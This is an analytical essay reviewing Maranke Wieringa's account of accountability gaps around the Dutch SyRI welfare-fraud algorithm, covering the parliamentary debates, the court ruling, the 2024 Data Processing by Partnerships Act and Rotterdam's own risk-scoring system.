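Parliament had begun asking questions soon after the lawsuit started. In June 2018 Buitenweg and the D66 member Kees Verhoeven proposed a motion calling on the government to publish information about SyRI's data, algorithms and methods, and to have the system audited for discrimination and other unintended harm. The Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, shows that the minister for legal protection asked them to postpone the motion because SyRI was the responsibility of state secretary Tamara van Ark.

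Van Ark rejected the request two days later. Wieringa writes that Van Ark denied the motion, but only the House could vote it down. In written questions that the House published in October, Buitenweg still described the motion as held over. The House could have put much more pressure on the government by adopting it, but had not done so four months later.

Written questions achieved more. Buitenweg submitted hers in October 2018, after AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decisions, published an article about the 113 files in Capelle. She asked what the figures meant, whether the ministry would keep records that let others check how it had carried out each project, and whether it would report on SyRI every year. Journalists had found the figures, but what they measured was established only when the state secretary answered Buitenweg, as an MP's questions required.

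Buitenweg returned to the subject in November 2019, asking when Van Ark had learned of the poor results in Capelle. She found the answers incomplete and evasive, and asked again on 21 January 2020, two weeks before the judgment.

### Borrowed power

The Coalition could not force the ministry to explain SyRI or stop using it. A court could, but only if somebody sued, which the Coalition did. Journalists also reported on the case, and their reports helped prompt MPs and councillors to question the government.

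The early warnings about SyRI eventually proved useful. Wieringa lists the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State among those who made the Coalition's campaign and the court's ruling possible. For instance, the judges remarked that it was hard to imagine personal data outside SyRI's list, which closely resembles what the Council had written in 2014. The court could act on this observation, whereas the Council could only advise the government.

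The table condenses Wieringa's comparison of the forums.

| Forum | Kinds of question | Power over the government | Depended on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Authority, Council of State | Decision-making, functionality, deployment | Little or none (diagonal) | Politicians | Negative advice; a penalty, later repealed |
| Parliament, city councils | Decision-making, functionality, deployment | Formal (vertical) | Nobody listed | Law passed without debate; later, answers to questions |
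| Privacy Coalition, citizens | Decision-making, functionality, deployment | Informal (horizontal) | Media, court | Lawsuit and public debate |
| Court | Functionality, deployment | Formal (vertical) | Privacy Coalition, to bring the case | Legislation declared non-binding |
| Media | Decision-making, deployment | Informal (horizontal) | Other media | Public debate; pressure on other forums |

The row for parliament combines two very different periods. Parliament asked all three kinds of question about SyRI, but it asked most of them five years after it could have refused to authorise the system.

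### Talking past one another at the hearing

At the hearing in October 2019, Maranke Wieringa noticed that the parties were arguing about different things. When the judges asked about the aims of the lawsuit, the Coalition talked about public values and whether a system like SyRI should exist at all. In its view, SyRI changed the relationship between citizens and the state, because people might not know that the system had singled them out, or why. The state replied that SyRI was technically simple and merely supported existing work. This did not answer the objection, because a simple scoring rule can put innocent people under suspicion too.

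The court could test only the legislation against the European Convention on Human Rights. It could not rule on the SyRI software itself, and it declined to say how much value society should attach to the interests at stake. A reviewer of Wieringa's paper pointed out that courts can sometimes comment on such matters, and Wieringa answers that this one explicitly refrained. The Coalition won its case, but the court did not answer the question the Coalition cared about most.

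Wieringa probably draws the contrast too sharply, though, by listing only functionality and deployment as the court's concerns. When the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State objected that SyRI was disproportionate, Wieringa classed their objection as a question about decision-making. The court asked much the same question when it looked for a fair balance, but it left open whether the Netherlands should want a system like SyRI if the government could build one with proper safeguards.

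## What lessons does Wieringa draw, and do they hold up?

Wieringa finds two accountability gaps in the SyRI case. The first arose when parliament approved SyRI without examining why the government wanted it, how it would work or where agencies would use it. The second arose when the court stopped SyRI without answering whether such a system should exist, which was the Privacy Coalition's main question.

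Wieringa concludes from the first gap that accountability for algorithms depends mainly on how alert politicians are before they approve a system, because other forums find it very difficult to repair the failure later. Politicians should therefore ask all three kinds of question then, about decision-making, functionality and deployment, and be wary when a government presents an algorithm as a mere instrument. Wieringa's more hopeful lesson is that overlapping forums can make up for one another's weaknesses.

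### Missing questions or missing power?

The weakness in the advice to ask more questions is that, by Wieringa's own account, the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State had between them raised all three kinds of question about SyRI or its predecessors. They could not stop the bill. Parliament could have, but it did not pursue their objections.

Wieringa could reply that this is why parliament matters, since the right questions achieve little until somebody with the power to refuse takes them up. That seems correct, but it calls for a different remedy. A checklist mainly helps MPs who already want to scrutinise a bill. In 2013, it would have been more useful to have a rule that no bill could pass without debate while the privacy regulator still objected to it. That would have forced a debate on SyRI, though not necessarily a good one.

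Timing was also a problem. In September 2013 the House could have asked why the government wanted SyRI, but many questions about functionality had no answer yet, because the list of data categories came with the decree a year later and each project then chose its own indicators. MPs would have had to ask again once the decree was ready and when the first projects reported.

Wieringa writes that the difficulty of repairing an early failure is partly an old problem, but that algorithms make it worse. The SyRI case alone can't establish this, since Wieringa doesn't compare it with an ordinary law that passed through parliament with as little scrutiny. The claim is still plausible, because a minister who changes the conditions for a benefit has to publish the new rule, whereas the ministry could adjust SyRI's risk model in secret.

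### More than a tool

Describing an algorithm as only speeding up work that officials already do hides the choices politicians have to make, as an example from Vervloesem shows. In November 2019 the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom gave SyRI its Big Brother Award, a satirical prize for the year's biggest invasion of privacy. Carsten Herstel, a director-general at the ministry, accepted it and told the audience that the government should naturally get an alert when someone receives a rent allowance and also owns the house. Ronald Huissen of the Platform for Civil Rights Protection, one of the claimants, countered that the government already knew who owned which house and could check before granting the allowance.

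Both men were describing the same comparison of two files. In Herstel's version the state pays first and later treats the recipient as a suspect, while in Huissen's it prevents the wrong payment. A more accurate algorithm would not settle which is better. (Checks beforehand could not replace all later ones, since people's circumstances change after they start receiving a benefit.)

Maranke Wieringa sided with Huissen in the same article, which AlgorithmWatch published in 2020. Wieringa told Vervloesem that SyRI came from "a repressive welfare state" that did not trust its citizens. The government could instead check who was entitled to an allowance, perhaps with fewer data sources. Wieringa also questioned why municipalities used a fraud detection system to improve living standards in a neighbourhood, which it was not designed to do.

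People can recognise that a choice is political and still choose badly. Given the mood in 2013, the House might well have approved SyRI after a full debate. A later case from Rotterdam is a warning. In *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues (2025) studied how the city's politicians discussed data-driven technology in welfare. In 2018 the council considered a motion stating that 20 to 30 per cent of Turkish Dutch people on welfare hid assets abroad. Council members objected that the figure came from a foreign commercial agency of doubtful reliability, and the alderman (a member of the city's executive) was also critical.

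Even so, the risk profile for a 2019 experiment to find hidden foreign assets included birth outside the Netherlands. The city stopped using country of birth only after the Socialist Party attacked the experiment as discriminatory in 2021. Kersing and colleagues conclude that a political stereotype had entered the profile. Political debate had earlier helped to spread that stereotype.

### Did the court really answer a different question?

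In 2019, before the ruling, Maranke Wieringa wrote a web article with Gerwin van Schie and Mirjam van de Vinne. Utrecht University lists it under a title that translates as "The discussion about SyRI must be about more than privacy alone". Wieringa makes a similar complaint about the judgment in describing the second accountability gap.

But the coalition itself made a privacy argument, and won on it. The judges also looked beyond the secrecy of personal data and considered whether anyone could check the risk model and whether it might be biased. Wieringa writes that the coalition and the court both saw SyRI as fundamentally changing the relation between citizen and state. If so, their views did not differ very much.

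The best reply is that claimants have to work within existing law. The court could not rule on how suspicious a welfare state should be, so the coalition had to present its objection to that suspicion as a privacy claim.

The government's response to the ruling also supports Wieringa. State secretary Tamara van Ark announced on 23 April 2020 that the state would not appeal. In her letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), she wrote that using data analysis and algorithms against fraud was legitimate, and that the court had said so too. She planned to develop a new instrument with enough privacy safeguards, and to consult the bodies that had worked with SyRI, such as the tax administration and the Inspectorate, along with other parties and experts. She did not name any organisation of people on benefits.

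Although the state lost, its minister could cite the judgment in favour of a successor to SyRI. A ruling on whether the Netherlands should want such a system would have been harder to use that way, but no court could have given one. The second gap therefore seems real, though it lies more in what the ruling left the government free to do than in the judges' reasoning.

### How much did the lawsuit achieve?

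SyRI was already performing poorly when the court ruled, with two unproductive projects and three cancelled ones. Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer that no projects were running and that no new requests had come in for some time. One of her reasons for not appealing was that an instrument had to be effective and useful to the agencies, and SyRI had not proved to be.

SyRI might therefore have fallen out of use without a lawsuit. Its performance influenced whether the state kept defending it, although Wieringa does not list performance as the central concern of any forum. But while the legislation remained in force, a minister could have improved the model and started again. The ruling ended that possibility, and Van Ark said that the ministry would not consider any new request.

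The better evidence for the lawsuit's influence is the response it prompted on systems other than SyRI. Vervloesem reports that the tax authority and the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, responded to the judgment by reassessing their own fraud detection systems. Van Ark promised to look more broadly at risk models in social security, citing both the judgment and new government guidelines on data analysis. These systems were still in use, so changes to them could matter more to people on benefits than the end of SyRI, which hardly anyone was using.

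### Can there be too many forums?

In 2005, the public administration scholar Jonathan Koppell coined the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for the trouble that can follow when an organisation faces a growing number of demands for accountability, some of which may conflict. Wieringa sides with scholars who see advantages in having several accountability forums, and offers SyRI as an example.

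The forums did make up for one another's weaknesses, but slowly. The ruling came more than seven years after the first official warnings about the bill, and it depended on a coalition that could find funding, lawyers and famous supporters. People affected by a less notorious algorithm may have none of these.

SyRI is also a poor test of Koppell's worry that organisations will struggle to satisfy incompatible demands. Most of the ministry's questioners wanted more information, and it gave all of them very little. The demands did conflict in 2013, but the conflict shows that an extra forum does not necessarily push a government towards more care: the Data Protection Authority wanted a less intrusive system, while the VVD asked why agencies would not have to follow up every risk indication.

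Wieringa also advises campaigners that different forums need different accounts, so a strategy should consider which questions each forum can deal with. The coalition seems to have understood this, since it took its legal case to the judges and the larger question to television.

### "SyRI 2.0" and "Super SyRI"

After the judgment, Maranke Wieringa told Vervloesem that a "SyRI 2.0" would probably be SyRI "but less opaque". Wieringa said the government had met earlier objections by passing a law, and would now make another "lazy fix" by adding transparency. Van Ark's plan for a new instrument with better safeguards fits the first part of this forecast, that SyRI would have a successor.

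On 24 April 2020, the day after her letter, the government introduced the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (*Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, or WGS). Critics called it "Super SyRI". A month later the coalition wrote to the cabinet about the bill. The letter, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), opened with a reminder that the government had just decided not to appeal the SyRI ruling.

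The nickname is a little misleading. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists four existing partnerships that the Act covers, and none has benefit fraud as its stated aim. They deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, hidden criminal or untaxed assets, and complex cases involving both crime and care, such as domestic violence. The Act therefore did not replace SyRI, and it cannot show whether Wieringa was right about a replacement. But it does govern the pooling of personal data by many organisations, so it is a fair place to look for what lawmakers had learned.

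The table sets the court's main objections to SyRI beside the rules in Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024).

| Objection to SyRI | Rule in the 2024 Act | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The public could not learn how the risk model worked | Partnerships must explain their patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic, to the public | The Act does not say how detailed the explanation must be |
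| Nobody could verify the results | Partnerships may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check | Someone still has to do the checking |
| No outside body reviewed a project beforehand | A committee assesses whether new or changed processing is lawful | The participants set up the committee, and it can only make proposals |
| The regulator had only general supervision afterwards | Partnerships must commission regular privacy audits and send the regulator the results | The audits also come afterwards |

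The Act also requires anyone who receives results to report back at least once a year on how useful they were and, if nothing came of them, to explain why. Each partnership must publish an annual report on this feedback, unless publication would seriously endanger its work. In Capelle, where nobody followed up SyRI's leads, such a rule would at least have required an explanation.

In other respects the Act goes further than SyRI did. Private companies can join a partnership, which may generally keep personal data for up to five years. The Act also lets participants turn coded data back into names when an analysis points to an "increased risk". The Council of State criticised the same criterion in the SyRI bill in 2012.

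Parliament took much more trouble over this bill than over SyRI, spending four years on it. The Senate held a plenary debate, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, whereas it had passed SyRI without one. The Dutch IT news site Computable reports that the Data Protection Authority opposed several drafts. The union FNV and a national council representing people on benefits feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government amended the bill, and the Senate approved it in June 2024.

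Parliament also kept some control over later changes. A second law, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024), requires the government to involve Parliament when it wants to add other partnerships. According to the Council of State's advice on the proposal (Staatscourant, 2023), the minister could act first only in urgent cases. The Act took effect on 1 March 2025. According to Staatsblad (2025), the government could not set a starting date for the rules adding participants to two of the partnerships until a separate parliamentary procedure was over.

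The Act provides for much more than openness, so calling all this a lazy fix would be unfair. But Wieringa's underlying worry still applies, because lawmakers made the pooling of data easier to check while keeping the idea that the state may search pooled data for people who look risky.

### Algorithms that never reach parliament

SyRI was unusual because it needed an Act of Parliament and attracted famous writers and a UN rapporteur. A city can introduce its own algorithm without any of this, so lessons about parliament may not apply there. The Rotterdam study offers some evidence on what happens when a city does so.

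Kersing and colleagues used software to search the agendas of 150 council meetings from 2016 to 2023 for words about data-driven technology in work and income, the department that handles benefits. They found none in four of the eight years. When the council did discuss the subject, it was reacting to a scandal or to criticism, such as a report by auditors. The search probably missed some relevant debates. The motion about foreign assets came before the council in 2018, for example, but the search found no match that year because the debate was then about fraud and not yet about a risk profile.

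Rotterdam also had its own fraud algorithm, which the consultancy Accenture had developed as a pilot. From 2018 to 2021, the city used an improved version to score people on benefits and select some for re-examination. It kept using this system after the mayor cancelled the SyRI project in Bloemhof and Hillesluis in July 2019. The city's Audit Office warned in 2021 that the algorithm could produce biased results, and in 2023 journalists revealed that it had unfairly singled out young single mothers. Kersing and colleagues found that the full council tended to discuss outside systems such as SyRI and left the city's own algorithm mainly to committees.

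Aldermen and council members said they lacked the time and knowledge to question such systems. One alderman wrote that the risk model involved "complex mathematical" questions and remained difficult to understand fully. These accounts support Wieringa's first lesson and suggest that the problem went beyond one careless vote in 2013.

The study also shows a risk in dividing questions into kinds. Kersing and colleagues describe "content chopping", in which politicians and officials split an issue into technical, ethical and political pieces and deal with them in separate documents or meetings. When auditors asked for more openness about the model, the alderman referred the council to one note on how it worked and another on how re-examinations took place. He also mentioned a letter about the human side, which the researchers could not find.

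At a technical session for council members, two data analysts explained the algorithm with a table of twelve apples, some of which were to become apple sauce. One of them said that none of their sorting rules was flawless, but did not mention what a mistake would mean for a person on benefits. A council could similarly take Wieringa's three kinds of question separately, discussing functionality in one meeting and decision-making in another, and never ask how many wrongly flagged people it would accept. The questions need to be discussed together.

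Rotterdam introduced new rules in 2022, including a public register of algorithms, an external advisory board and a human rights assessment during development. Kersing and colleagues consider these a step forward but note that the rules rely heavily on experts, so it is unclear whether elected politicians will have more say. They studied documents and recordings from one city, without interviews, and warn against assuming that other places work the same way.

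Wieringa's later paper, *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms* (2025), draws on interviews, documents and four years of contact with Dutch municipalities to sort them into four types: frontrunners, fast fashionistas, conscientious cat-observers and slowpokes. The third name presumably comes from a Dutch expression for waiting to see how things turn out. Wieringa does not prescribe one strategy for every municipality, because two can use identical software in different ways, with different legal and social consequences. For those just starting out, however, the cat-observers' approach may best fit current demands for accountability. That approach depends on other municipalities going first and on their mistakes becoming public, and in Rotterdam it took an audit office and a team of journalists to expose them.
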